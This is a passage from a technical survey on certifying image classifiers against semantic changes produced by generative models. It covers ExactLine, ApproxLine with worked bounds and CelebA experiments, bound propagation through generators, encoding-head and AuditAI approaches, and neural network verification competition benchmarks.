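Adding a generator removes part of this advantage because it makes the path longer. A classifier tested on its own receives a straight line of images, whereas one placed after a generator receives a path that curves through image space as edges move and features appear. A longer path usually crosses more of the classifier's boundaries. The generator also adds bends of its own to produce these changes. Mirman and colleagues call the number of pieces a model's "generative resolution" and expect better generators to produce more of them.

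The exact method also stores a full set of layer values for every point on the list. For a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, the pixel values alone take about 49 kilobytes in single precision, so roughly 240,000 points would fill the 12 gigabytes on the graphics card that Mirman and colleagues used. Their decoder for CelebA faces had 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector behind it another 24,676, and the exact method frequently ran out of memory. It succeeded on every pair with a digit decoder of the same size and a similar detector. This suggests that the detail in the pictures matters as well as the number of neurons, although the two decoders also differed in type and length of training.

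Processing the segment in shorter stretches, as Sotoudeh and Thakur do, saves memory but does not reduce the total work. The alternative is to merge pieces and give up some exactness.

### Smooth output layers

ExactLine also fails on the smooth final layer of most image generators, often a sigmoid or tanh. The sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-x})$, turns a straight piece into a curve, so the two endpoints no longer determine the points between them. The classifier's first layer then sums many such curves, and no general formula gives the points where the sum crosses zero.

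No one knows whether an algorithm can decide every verification question about networks with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that this problem is decidable if and only if the arithmetic of real numbers with the exponential function is. The logician Alfred Tarski asked whether that arithmetic is decidable, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) lists the question as open. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) cites proofs that, for several other smooth functions, including the arctangent, exact verification is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

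A smooth output layer removes the finite list of pieces, and with it the exact positions where the class changes. This has limited effect in practice, because interval arithmetic on small enough segments can still prove that a margin is positive along the whole line, and a fine enough search will find any negative margin. Only cases where the lowest margin is exactly zero remain undecided.

Researchers can keep the list by building the generator with a piecewise linear output. SyReNN accepts "hard tanh", which is flat, then a straight ramp, then flat again. Yuan and colleagues built a similar ramp from two ReLUs, $\text{ReLU}(1 - \text{ReLU}(x))$, which falls from 1 to 0 as $x$ rises from 0 to 1. Changing an existing generator's output layer changes its images, so the generator normally has to be retrained, and the certificate then covers the retrained generator's images.

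### An exact formula for vision-language models

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) computes exact answers without a generator. A vision-language model such as CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Both encoders produce embeddings, which are vectors of length 1 in the same space. Each class $c$ has a prompt, such as "a photo of a gyoza", with embedding $u_c$. To classify an image with embedding $z$, the model picks the class with the largest inner product $\langle z, u_c \rangle$.

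Yang and colleagues describe a visible change with two prompts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The embeddings of the prompts span a plane. The method splits $z$ into a part in this plane, of length $r$, and a part $z_\perp$ perpendicular to it. It then rotates the first part towards the second prompt and leaves $z_\perp$ alone:

$$\gamma(\varphi) = r(\cos\varphi\, e_1 + \sin\varphi\, e_2) + z_\perp,$$

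where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane. The difference between the scores of any two classes is then

$$m(\varphi) = A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C,$$

with constants $A$, $B$ and $C$ that follow directly from the embeddings. Unless it is constant, this function is zero at no more than two angles in a full turn, and a standard formula gives them. Solving for every pair of classes and sorting the angles splits the range into intervals on which the class is constant. Cosines cause no trouble here because there are no further layers for them to pass through.

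The end of the range can come from the second prompt or from a reference photograph that shows the change. For one photograph of gyoza, with the range scaled from 0 to 1, the network's answer stays "gyoza" up to 0.77 and then becomes "samosa". When the second prompt asks for "a soft photo of gyoza" instead, the answer changes to "dumplings" at 0.63.

To test whether the rotation follows real changes, Yang and colleagues collected sequences of images in which one property gradually changes. They embedded each sequence, fitted an arc to it, and measured the fraction of the arc on which the class stayed the same. They compared this with the same fraction for their rotation. On AI-generated sequences, the two fractions differed by 0 to 9.6 percentage points on average when a prompt set the end of the range, and by 0 to 7.5 when an image did. Their baseline, a straight interpolation between the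 first and last images, differed by 8.4 to 19.3 points. On real photographs of cars in different colours, the errors were 11.3 points with a prompt, 6.2 with an image and 32.8 for the baseline. The prompt version did slightly worse than the baseline on aircraft backgrounds, with an error of 14.9 points against 13.0.

This is moderate evidence at best. The reference arcs lie in CLIP's own embedding space, and Yang and colleagues used CLIP to help order the real photographs, so the test partly compares the model with itself. Some errors of zero come from sequences in which the class never changes, and they acknowledge that these sequences give little information about where a boundary lies. They label the baseline ExactLine, but their version of CLIP contains smooth layers, which ExactLine cannot handle exactly. The comparison also provides no evidence about segments in a generator's latent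 space.

The method needs no training data for each new change, but it produces no images. The path lies entirely in embedding space, and there may be no photograph whose embedding is $\gamma(\varphi)$. Yang and colleagues illustrate the path with the nearest photographs from a dataset. The proof covers neither these photographs nor the image encoder, so a real photograph of a more triangular gyoza could have an embedding off the path. To link the path to visible change, the method assumes that the strength of a property in an image equals the inner product of the image's embedding with that of the text.

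Yang and colleagues allow for some error in this assumption with a budget $\delta$, the greatest distance between the embeddings of a matching image and text. The answer is safe if the winning class $c$ beats every other class $c'$ by more than $\delta\,\|u_c - u_{c'}\|$. Since $\gamma(\varphi)$ has length 1, $c$ cannot beat $c'$ by more than $\|u_c - u_{c'}\|$, so the condition can be met only if $\delta$ is below 1. For unit vectors, a distance below 1 means an inner product above 0.5, but matching images and captions in CLIP typically have an inner product around 0.3. No answer could be certified with a budget large enough to cover that distance. Yang and colleagues tried a range of budgets but did not estimate the real one, and they warn against treating their certificates as guarantees for arbitrary real-world changes or for safety-critical use.

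## How does ApproxLine trade exactness for scale?

ExactLine fails on a generator when its list of straight pieces no longer fits in memory. ApproxLine, the verifier that Mirman and colleagues introduced in 2020, shortens the list by keeping part of the path as exact line segments and covering runs of short neighbouring segments with boxes, which take less memory. Any property ApproxLine proves is true, but it sometimes fails to prove a true property because the boxes also contain images that the generator cannot make.

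In June 2021, Mirman and colleagues, joined by Alexander Hägele and Pavol Bielik, presented a later version, GenProve, at the programming languages conference PLDI. Like ApproxLine, GenProve tracks non-convex sets of layer values, and probability distributions over them, and gives deterministic and probabilistic guarantees. But they gave it a broader purpose, presenting it as a verifier for the whole range of visible changes that generative models can learn, including age and hair colour as well as the turned heads and moustaches of the 2020 experiments.

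### Segments and boxes

At every layer, ApproxLine keeps a list of pieces that together contain every value the layer can take along the path. Each piece is either a segment, stored as its two endpoints, or a box, stored as a centre $c$ and a radius $r$ that each have one entry per neuron.

It treats segments as ExactLine does, cutting them wherever a ReLU's input changes sign and then applying the layer to the endpoints. Boxes go through the layer by interval arithmetic. For a linear layer with weights $M$ and bias $b$,

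$$c \mapsto Mc + b, \qquad r \mapsto |M|\,r,$$

where $|M|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU layer, the algorithm applies the ReLU to the two ends of each range. A box therefore remains a single box, however many ReLUs change sign inside it.

Between layers, the algorithm can relax the list by replacing a segment with the smallest box that contains it, or several boxes with the smallest box that contains them all. Both steps only enlarge the set, so the list still contains every true value at the last layer. If the margin is positive on every piece there, the certificate holds for the whole path.

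The pieces form a thin chain along the path, so they can leave out the average of the two end images. Any single convex set that covers the path must include that average.

Boxing a run of segments saves some memory immediately, because one box replaces all the points inside the run. Most of the saving comes in later layers, where each segment might have been cut many more times but the box is never cut. The box is less precise because it ignores how the neurons vary together, and interval arithmetic usually makes this imprecision worse with every further layer. Boxing early therefore saves more memory than boxing late, but tends to give looser bounds.

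### Choosing which segments to box

ApproxLine is the same as ExactLine when it uses no relaxation, and the same as interval arithmetic when it boxes the latent segment at the start. Between these extremes, Mirman and colleagues control how much it approximates with a relaxation percentage $p$, between 0 and 1, and a clustering parameter $k$.

Their rule applies before each convolutional layer, which is a layer that slides small filters over the image. It affects only chains of connected segments with more than 1,000 points. Suppose a chain has $t$ points. The algorithm walks along it and boxes one segment after another until one of these things happens:

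- it reaches the end of the chain;
- it has visited more than $t/k$ points;
- it meets a segment longer than the $p$-th percentile of segment lengths in the chain.

It then merges the boxes from this run into one, skips the next segment, and starts a new run.

For a chain of 20,000 points with $k = 100$ and $p = 0.02$, a run covers about 200 points at most, and only the shortest 2% of segments, measured by the distance between layer values, qualify for boxing. Inside the generator, the picture usually hardly changes along a short segment, so the segment's box is small.

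The published values of $p$ and $k$ are starting points. When ApproxLine runs out of memory, it restarts with a larger $p$ and a $k$ that is 5% smaller, down to a minimum of 5. In the main speed comparison, each restart multiplies $p$ by 1.5, so a run starting at 0.02 reaches the maximum of 1 after ten restarts. Many verifiers start with coarse settings and refine them. ApproxLine starts with precise settings because Mirman and colleagues found this faster, as their runs only occasionally ran out of memory and rarely ran out of time.

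### Bounding a fraction of the path

The probabilistic version gives each piece a weight equal to the share of the latent segment it represents. The latent segment starts with weight 1 and uniformly distributed codes. When the algorithm cuts a segment, it divides the weight in proportion to the lengths of the parts, and the codes stay uniform on each part. A box receives the total weight of the segments it replaces. From then on, the algorithm tracks how much of the path is in the box, but not where in the box it lies.

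At the last layer, let $e$ be the weight of all the parts of segments on which the answer is right. The algorithm can compute $e$ exactly by cutting the segments where the margin is zero. If box $j$ has weight $\lambda_j$, the fraction of the path with the right answer lies between

$$l = e + \sum_{j \in L} \lambda_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad u = e + \sum_{j \in U} \lambda_j,$$

where $L$ contains the boxes on which the answer is right everywhere and $U$ those on which it is right at one point or more. The gap $u - l$ is the total weight of the boxes that straddle the decision boundary, so a box that lies clear of the boundary costs no precision at all. An upper bound below 1 is also useful, since it proves that the classifier fails somewhere on the path.

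ApproxLine carries weights through every layer because the fraction of generated images that are classified correctly depends on how those images are distributed. A deterministic guarantee doesn't need the weights, since we could prove that all generated images lie in some set $S$, then prove separately that the classifier is right on all of $S$. The same approach doesn't work for fractions. A classifier could be right on 95% of the volume of $S$ and still be wrong on most generated images, if those images are concentrated in the other 5%. The general technique of tracking the distribution itself is called probabilistic abstract interpretation, and Mirman and colleagues believe they were the first to apply it to neural networks.

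Earlier tools for bounding probabilities work poorly on generated images. Mirman and colleagues argue that PROVEN, which uses convex relaxations, would give a lower bound of zero here because its bounds must also allow for nonsensical images, such as the average of the endpoints. Interval arithmetic with a single box of weight 1 is also limited. It can prove that the answer is always right or never right, but not that the fraction of right answers lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

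### A worked example

Mirman and colleagues illustrate the method with an image of two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The generator turns the latent segment into a chain of four segments with corners

$$(1, 2),\quad (-1, 3),\quad (-1, 3.5),\quad (1, 4.5),\quad (3.5, 2)$$

and weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The classifier applies a ReLU to both values and then computes two scores:

$$s_1 = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2, \qquad s_2 = x_1 - 0.25\,x_2.$$

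We want to know on what fraction of the path $s_1$ is greater than $s_2$.

On the first segment, $x_1$ falls from 1 to −1, so the ReLU cuts the segment in the middle and each half gets a weight of 0.1. The same happens on the third segment, where $x_1$ rises from −1 to 1. After the ReLU there are six segments, shown here with their weights above the arrows:

$$(1,2) \xrightarrow{0.1} (0,2.5) \xrightarrow{0.1} (0,3) \xrightarrow{0.2} (0,3.5) \xrightarrow{0.1} (0,4) \xrightarrow{0.1} (1,4.5) \xrightarrow{0.4} (3.5,2).$$

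The first five are close together, so we put them in one box, with $x_1$ between 0 and 1, $x_2$ between 2 and 4.5, and a weight of 0.6. (The actual rule would leave such a short chain alone.) Interval arithmetic then gives

$$s_1 \in [1,\ 2.75], \qquad s_2 \in [-1.125,\ 0.5].$$

The lowest possible $s_1$ is above the highest possible $s_2$, so the answer is right on the whole box. On the remaining segment, $s_1$ stays at 2.75 while $s_2$ rises from −0.125 to 3, so the answer is wrong at the far end and no deterministic certificate exists. Counting only the pieces on which the answer is right everywhere gives a lower bound of 0.6.

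Mirman and colleagues point out that the bound can be sharper because the distribution on the segment is uniform. The score $s_2$ reaches 2.75 after a fraction $2.875/3.125 = 0.92$ of the segment, so the segment contributes $0.4 \times 0.92 = 0.368$. The lower and upper bounds then both equal the exact answer, 0.968, and the algorithm stores only four points instead of seven.

A different choice of box would have been worse:

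| Segments in a box | Points stored | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| the first five | 4 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| only the last | 8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| all six | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The last segment is the longest and crosses the decision boundary, so boxing it alone loses precision without saving memory. The rule of boxing short segments avoids this mistake, but it can still box a short segment that crosses the boundary, because the rule doesn't depend on where the boundary is.

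### One hundred pairs of faces

The main experiment used CelebA photographs at 64 by 64 pixels, with the face decoder and attribute detector on which the exact method often ran out of memory. Mirman and colleagues built the autoencoder from CycleGAN, a GAN originally designed to translate pictures from one style to another, and gave it 32 latent coordinates.

The ApproxLine evaluation used 100 random pairs of photographs whose labels matched on all 40 attributes, and joined the latent codes of each pair with a line segment. For each attribute, each method bounded the fraction of the segment on which the detector gave the same answer as at the start. Every method had 60 seconds per pair. If a method ran out of time or memory, its bounds were recorded as 0 and 1, a width of 1.

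| Method | Average time (seconds) | Average width of the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| HZono (zonotopes) | 0.01 | 1 |
| Sampling | 54.4 | 0.89 |
| Exact | 36.5 | 0.80 |
| ApproxLine | 26.1 | 0.00185 |

HZono was by far the fastest method but proved nothing. The exact method gives a width of 0 whenever it finishes, so its average width of 0.80 means it failed on about 80 of the 100 pairs, mostly because it ran out of memory. ApproxLine must have succeeded on every pair, because one failure would have raised its average width by 0.01.

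The comparison with the exact method is fair for the hardware of the time. Some graphics cards now have more than ten times the memory of the one in this experiment, so the exact method would probably settle more of these pairs today.

The comparison with sampling puts sampling at a greater disadvantage than it appears to. Mirman and colleagues required 99.99% confidence and an interval narrower than 0.002, a target they chose to match ApproxLine's best result. For an attribute that is correct on 90% of the path, meeting that target takes about 1.4 million decoded images. They then discarded the result and sampled again, because stopping as soon as the interval looks narrow enough can make the stated confidence wrong. If sampling ran out of time, they recorded a width of 1, even if the interval had already narrowed to a percentage point or two. At the same confidence, an interval of plus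 or minus 2.5 percentage points needs only about 2,200 images.

A user who wants a rough percentage has little reason to prefer ApproxLine to sampling. Its advantage is that it can prove that a fraction is exactly 1, which no number of samples can do.

The approximation was less useful on handwritten digits, where the time it saved hardly justified the loss of exactness. Mirman and colleagues ran ApproxLine with $p = 0.95$ and $k = 25$, much coarser settings than the ones they started from for faces. It took 3.0 seconds per pair and gave an average width of 0.14, while the exact method took 6.1 seconds and gave a width of 0.

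The digit networks were also probably smaller than the paper's main text indicates. The main text lists 74,128 neurons for both the digit decoder and the face decoder, but the digit decoder's layer sizes in the appendix add up to 14,512. The digit detector has 23,820 neurons in the main text and 4,804 in the appendix. If the appendix is right, the digit networks were about five times smaller than the face networks, which would help explain why the exact method never ran out of memory on them. The experiment would then be weak evidence that the dig­its being plainer pictures was the reason.

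### Turned heads and an added moustache

Mirman and colleagues also used ApproxLine to compare generative models. They trained two VAEs and two of the CycleGAN autoencoders, one of each with 32 latent coordinates and one of each with 64. For each model, they took the segment between a photograph of a turned head and its mirror image. They then bounded the fraction of that segment on which the detector was right, averaged over the 40 attributes.

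The lower bounds ranged from 0.82 for the smaller VAE to 0.90 for the larger CycleGAN model. Every calculation took less than 50 seconds, and the upper bounds were at most 0.000003 higher. The bounds are therefore tight enough to show that the models differ on this segment. But all four results come from a single photograph, so they are weak evidence about which kind of model rotates heads best in general.

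In the worst of these four models, 32 of the 40 attributes were stable. Mirman and colleagues report that the detector's answer did fail somewhere on the path for each of the remaining attributes, so the method's imprecision was not the cause. Some of these failures were large. If the model with the average of 0.82 is also the one with 32 stable attributes, the detector was right on only about a tenth of the path, on average, for the other eight.

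For the added moustache, the 30 stable attributes include "bald" and "young". The "no beard" prediction was right on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path, so it was provably wrong on more than 16%. If the answer changes only once along the path from $z$ to $z + 2m$, it changes at about $z + 1.67m$. The prediction should stay the same because a moustache is not a beard, but the moustache vector $m$ is a difference between average codes, and men with moustaches often have beards too. The later part of the path may therefore show an actual beard, and the detector would then be right to change its answer.

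### What the fraction measures

These percentages refer to codes spread evenly along a latent line, but equal steps along that line need not change the image equally. In the worked example, the generator's first two segments have the same weight, but the image moves more than four times as far along the first as along the second. A decoder could similarly turn a head mostly within a small part of the line, and the in-between poses would count for little in the percentages.

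An even spread also may not match how often a change occurs. The vector $m$ is the average difference between faces with and without a moustache, so a typical moustache should appear near $z + m$, halfway along the path. Suppose that all the "no beard" errors are at the far end. The prediction is then right on the whole first half and on about 67% of the second half, where the moustaches are heavier than average, so the overall figure of 83.5% is not the accuracy on either half.

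ApproxLine can also use non-uniform distributions, because cutting a segment only requires the probability on each side of the cut. Mirman and colleagues define the method for distributions in general, but use uniform ones in all their experiments. For a turned head, someone could measure how often each pose occurs in real photographs and weight the path accordingly. A deterministic certificate doesn't require choosing a distribution, because it covers every code on the segment.

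### Limits of the method

ApproxLine can cut segments exactly only if the network is piecewise linear. The decoders in these experiments meet this condition because they end in a linear layer rather than the usual smooth function that keeps pixel values in range. Interval arithmetic also works for a sigmoid or tanh, so a verifier could box every segment just before a smooth layer and use only boxes from there on, but it would then lose the exact segments throughout the classifier. The decoder and detector together have just under 100,000 neurons, much more than exact methods could handle in 2020 but far fewer than a generator of photorealistic faces needs.

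Mirman and colleagues describe their bounds as correct with complete certainty, which is true of the algorithm when the arithmetic is exact. But their program runs on a graphics card in PyTorch, which by default keeps about seven significant digits. The published pseudocode does not round the ends of the boxes outwards to allow for the lost digits, and it stores the endpoints of segments with no allowance for error. Over several layers with sums of hundreds or thousands of terms, rounding error could plausibly move a bound by more than 0.000003, the width that they report for turned heads. This hardly matters for a figure such as 0.82. For a claim that an attribute is stable on the entire path, it matters only if the detector's score comes very close to zero somewhere, which a strict proof would still have to rule out.

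ApproxLine's most serious restriction is that the latent set has to be a line segment. Any finite number of segments still leaves some combinations of changes uncovered. To certify a ball or a box of latent codes, a verifier has to propagate the whole region through the generator.

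## How are bounds carried through a generator and a classifier together?

A ball or box of latent codes can bend into far more flat pieces than a line does, so listing the pieces is rarely practical. Most verifiers use bound propagation instead. They enclose the latent set in a simple shape and compute, layer by layer, a new shape that contains every value the layer can take. The usual shapes are boxes of intervals, zonotopes and regions between linear functions. These shapes differ in how much information they preserve about which values rise and fall together.

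### Three kinds of bounds

The two-pixel example that illustrated ExactLine is small enough to try all three by hand. For a latent code $t$ between 0 and 1, the pixels and the margin are

$$x_1 = \text{ReLU}(1 - 2t), \qquad x_2 = \text{ReLU}(2t - 1),$$
$$s = 0.4 - x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

and the true margin is 0.4 for every $t$.

Interval bounds put both pixels between 0 and 1, their difference between −1 and 1, and the last ReLU between 0 and 1. The lowest margin these bounds allow is $0.4 - 1 + 0 = -0.6$, which is negative, so they don't certify the classification.

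Linear bounds keep the dependence on $t$. If the input $a$ of a ReLU can lie anywhere between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha a \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(a) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(a - l)}{u - l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

The upper bound is the line that joins the two ends of the graph. Methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly work backwards from the margin, replacing each ReLU with one of these two lines, until they reach a linear function of the latent code that is never above the margin. A linear function is easy to minimize over a box, because the minimum is reached with each coordinate at one end of its range. The same approach works for a sigmoid, which also fits between two lines.

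In the example, both ReLUs in the generator have inputs between −1 and 1, so $x_1 \le 1 - t$ and $x_2 \le t$. The classifier's ReLU is at least $\alpha(x_1 - x_2)$. Therefore

$$s \;\ge\; 0.4 - (1-\alpha)\,x_1 - \alpha\, x_2 \;\ge\; 0.4 - (1-\alpha)(1-t) - \alpha t,$$

and the lowest value of the last expression is $0.4 - \max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$. The simplest versions of the method set $\alpha$ to 0 or 1, which gives −0.6 again. The best choice, $\alpha = 0.5$, gives −0.1. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. But no slope can do better than −0.1 here, because that is the margin of the grey average image, which every convex set around the path contains.

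A zonotope writes every value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1. With $t = 0.5 + 0.5e$, the inputs of the generator's ReLUs are $-e$ and $e$, so the zonotope records that one rises as the other falls. Each ReLU that might change sign adds a new noise term to cover the error of treating it as linear:

$$x_1 = 0.25 - 0.5e + 0.25\,\varepsilon_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.25 + 0.5e + 0.25\,\varepsilon_2.$$

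After the classifier, the terms in $e$ cancel and the margin is $0.525 - 0.125\,\varepsilon_1 - 0.125\,\varepsilon_2 + 0.375\,\varepsilon_3$. Its lowest value is also −0.1.

### How the generator's error reaches the classifier

The input to the classifier's ReLU is really between −1 and 1, but the zonotope gives

$$x_1 - x_2 = -e + 0.25\,\varepsilon_1 - 0.25\,\varepsilon_2,$$

which ranges from −1.5 to 1.5. The extra width comes entirely from the generator, and it makes the classifier's own approximation worse. The upper line for a ReLU is $-lu/(u-l)$ too high at zero, which is 0.5 for the true range and 0.75 for the wider one. In a deep classifier this happens at every layer. Wider ranges also make more ReLUs look as if they might change sign, and each of those adds an error of its own.

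If a convex set around the generator's output includes the grey image, analysing the classifier more precisely does not help. Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, expect the same problem with real pictures. A convex bound in pixel space would be much larger than necessary, so the verifier could certify only a small range of codes. Their example is a face that may turn by no more than one degree, which would be useless in practice.

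### Splitting the latent set

Cutting the range of $t$ at 0.5 solves the problem in the example. On the first half, $1 - 2t$ is never negative, $2t - 1$ is never positive, and $x_1 - x_2$ is never negative. No ReLU input changes sign within either half, so linear bounds and zonotopes are exact on both. The table shows the lower bounds on the margin.

| Method | All of $t$ | First half | Second half |
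|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Linear bounds, $\alpha$ = 0 or 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Linear bounds, best $\alpha$ | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Zonotope | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Interval arithmetic still fails on the first half, where the margin is $0.4 - x_1 + x_1$, because it bounds the two copies of $x_1$ separately. On a piece of length $w$ the lower bound is $0.4 - 2w$, which is positive only if the piece is shorter than 0.2.

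One cut in the latent space settled all three ReLUs, two in the generator and one in the classifier, whereas splitting on a ReLU directly is only certain to settle that one. Latent splitting is therefore attractive when there are few latent coordinates, even if the two networks have many neurons. But if each coordinate has to be cut into eight parts, five coordinates give 32,768 pieces and 32 give about $8 \times 10^{28}$. Verifiers reduce this number by cutting only the pieces that fail verification, and by choosing the coordinate that seems to matter most. This helps if only a few coordinates matter much, but not if all 32 do.

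*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* shows how much splitting can achieve on networks with five inputs. In the ACAS Xu benchmark, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, 139 of the 186 properties are true. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved 54 of these 139. Agate, which uses plain intervals but splits the input, proved 85. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines optimised linear bounds with splitting and proved all 139. SuperSimple ran without a graphics card, so the comparison is not perfectly even. PyRAT, another entrant, split the inputs of small networks but split on ReLUs in larger ones.

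### Going around the decoder

Splitting does not make the decoder any smaller, but Hanspal and Lomuscio verify without it. They divide the classifier into its early layers, which turn an image into a list of features, and a "task head", which turns the features into class scores. An encoding head, a small invertible network attached between the two, maps the features to a latent code. To verify a latent set, they run the encoding head backwards to get a set of features and pass these through the task head. They need the decoder only to train the latent space and to show any counterexamples as images.

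They define three kinds of latent set: a segment between the codes of two images, an interval along a single coordinate that was trained to represent a particular change, and a region in which every coordinate can move by up to $\epsilon$. In the main test, a network classified the gender of CelebA faces, and each of the 100 segments joined the codes of a face and its mirror image. The same verifier handled both routes.

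| Route (64 by 64 images) | Activations | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 |
| Deeper decoder | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 |
| ResNet-18 decoder | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
| Encoding head, 32 coordinates | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Encoding head, 392 coordinates | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 |

The ResNet-18 decoder made the most realistic images of the three decoders, but no proofs succeeded with it. Using the encoding head, Hanspal and Lomuscio also verified ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 classifiers, proving 92% to 96% of segments in under five seconds each on average.

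The gain in speed is convincing, but the counts of proved segments are not comparable because the two routes prove different statements. With the small decoder, the classifier misclassified a decoded image on 39 segments, although blur may have caused some of those errors. The encoding-head route does not use decoded images. It covers a set of feature vectors, which are not guaranteed to be the features of a head turned to the intermediate angles. Since one layer was enough for the encoding head, the latent space is nearly the classifier's own feature space in different coordinates.

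Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge the concern that the classifier helps to define the test it has to pass. They answer that the early layers and the encoding head together are just an encoder, and that the reversed head does the job of a decoder followed by the early layers. This is partly right, because if the early layers give two images the same features, the classifier treats them alike. But the argument depends on how closely the reversed head matches the decoder followed by the early layers, and their counterexamples suggest that the match is loose. On CelebA, only 34% of the latent counterexamples still fooled the full classifier after decoding. A short search nearby then found a genuine counterexample in every case, so the latent ones were still informative. Hanspal and Lomuscio did not check whether the classifier gets any decoded images wrong on the segments they had proved safe,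 since their attacks on this pipeline used the reversed head, as their proofs did.

The method also does much better on lines than on regions. For many images, it proved that the classifier's answer was constant over almost the whole range of a coordinate trained to represent one change. When all 32 coordinates could vary at once, the largest $\epsilon$ at which any query succeeded was 0.01, and fewer than 10% succeeded at that size. The codes have a standard deviation of roughly 1, so a region that small contains hardly any visible change.

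### Training the classifier to share the latent space

Bharadhwaj and colleagues' framework, AuditAI, trains the classifier and the generative model around one encoder. The encoder outputs a latent code, which goes both to a decoder that reconstructs the image and to a small network that predicts the class. A certificate covers a range of codes, and the bounds only have to be carried through the small network. The model is trained for accurate classification, good generated images and tight bounds together, so the classifier is also trained to be easy to verify.

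For a network that detects glasses in high-resolution faces, they varied the part of the code that controls pose. The verified error, which is the fraction of test images for which the method could not prove a right answer over the whole range, was 1% at $\epsilon = 0.5$, 20% at 1.0 and 48% at 2.0. For a pneumonia detector on chest X-rays, it was 2%, 12% and 43%. The figures for the smaller ranges are good. Those at 2.0 are close to the 50% that a network would get on a balanced two-class test set by giving the same answer for every input.

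Bharadhwaj and colleagues also compared AuditAI on 100 ImageNet classes with a network trained to resist changes in pixel values. At the same verified error, AuditAI tolerated a 20% change in the latent code, against 0.21% for the other network, but its advantage was only about 20% when measured in pixels. The introduction gives the verified accuracy in this comparison as 88%, but the results table lists 0.88 as the verified error, which would mean that both networks were certified on only 12% of the images.

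Bypassing the decoder has a price. An auditor can't apply the method to a finished classifier, since the developer has to build the classifier around the shared encoder, and the auditor then relies on the developer's encoder to define what a turned head is. The proof also starts from the code, so nothing in it rules out that the encoder sends a real photograph of a turned head somewhere outside the certified range. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested this with scenes of towers whose brightness they changed directly in the pixels. Of 1,000 certified images, they counted 96 as open to attack at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 85 at $\epsilon = 1.5$. They take this as evidence of robustness, but a failure rate of nearly one in ten is high for something called a certificate. (The true rate may be lower, because they used a bound-propagation method to decide which images were open to attack, and such a method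 can fail on images that are actually safe.)

When the classifier is in use, the user encodes a new image and checks whether the relevant coordinate lies in a published range, which is calculated from the average and spread of the certified ranges around the training images. Passing this check does not mean that a proof covers the new image, because its other coordinates can be far from those of any image in the proofs.

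### Generators in the verification competition

Several benchmarks in the annual neural network verification competition include the generator in the network. One of them, LinearizeNN, joins a conditional GAN to a network that controls a taxiing aircraft, with two state variables and two latent variables as inputs. In another, a conditional GAN generates an image of the road ahead from a distance and four noise values, and a second network, trained alongside it, estimates the distance from the image. The images are 32 or 64 pixels wide, and Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, list the networks at 500,000 to 68 million parameters, some with transformer layers. These networks are far larger than those ApproxLine handled, but they have only five inputs.

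In 2026 the best tools nearly exhausted this road-scene benchmark:

| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Wrong | Unsolved, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 8 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 8 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 8 | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 12 | 0 | 5 |
| NNV | 0 | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| CORA | 0 | 7 | 0 | 14 |

Two developers built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came second in the competition overall. The table also shows that finding a counterexample is often easier than proving a property, since NNV and CORA found several counterexamples but proved nothing. SobolBox, which infers its answers from samples, got 19 cases right and two wrong, and the penalty for wrong answers brought its total to −110 points.

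More than half of the properties were false, so the second network's distance estimate often does not match the distance at which the GAN was meant to draw the vehicle. A proof shows only that the two networks agree, and both could be wrong about how far away the vehicle in the picture would really be.

Brix and colleagues describe the 2024 version of CORA as using polynomial zonotopes, which can be non-convex and so can follow a curved set of images. The 2026 version instead splits ordinary zonotopes and processes many pieces at once on a graphics card. The leading tools also combine convex bounds with splitting. Non-convex shapes are one answer to the double-exposure problem, but cutting the set into many nearly straight pieces has so far suited the hardware better.

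A third benchmark, from the team behind the verifier Marabou, covers real-world distribution shifts. It joins a generative model to a classifier of handwritten digits. The generative model takes a digit and a latent code and returns a sheared copy of the digit. The digit stays fixed, and the code varies over a ball centred on the average shear for that digit, which another network predicts. The joined network has 792 inputs, but 784 are the pixels of the fixed digit, so only eight vary. The benchmark has 72 problems, with an average time limit of five minutes. All three benchmarks counted towards the main ranking in 2026, where α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400 over 24 benchmarks. A tool gets the full 100 points on a benchmark for matching the best competitor, even if many problems stay unsolved, so the total measures performance relative to other tools, not how hard the problems still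 are.

### Certifying what a generator produces

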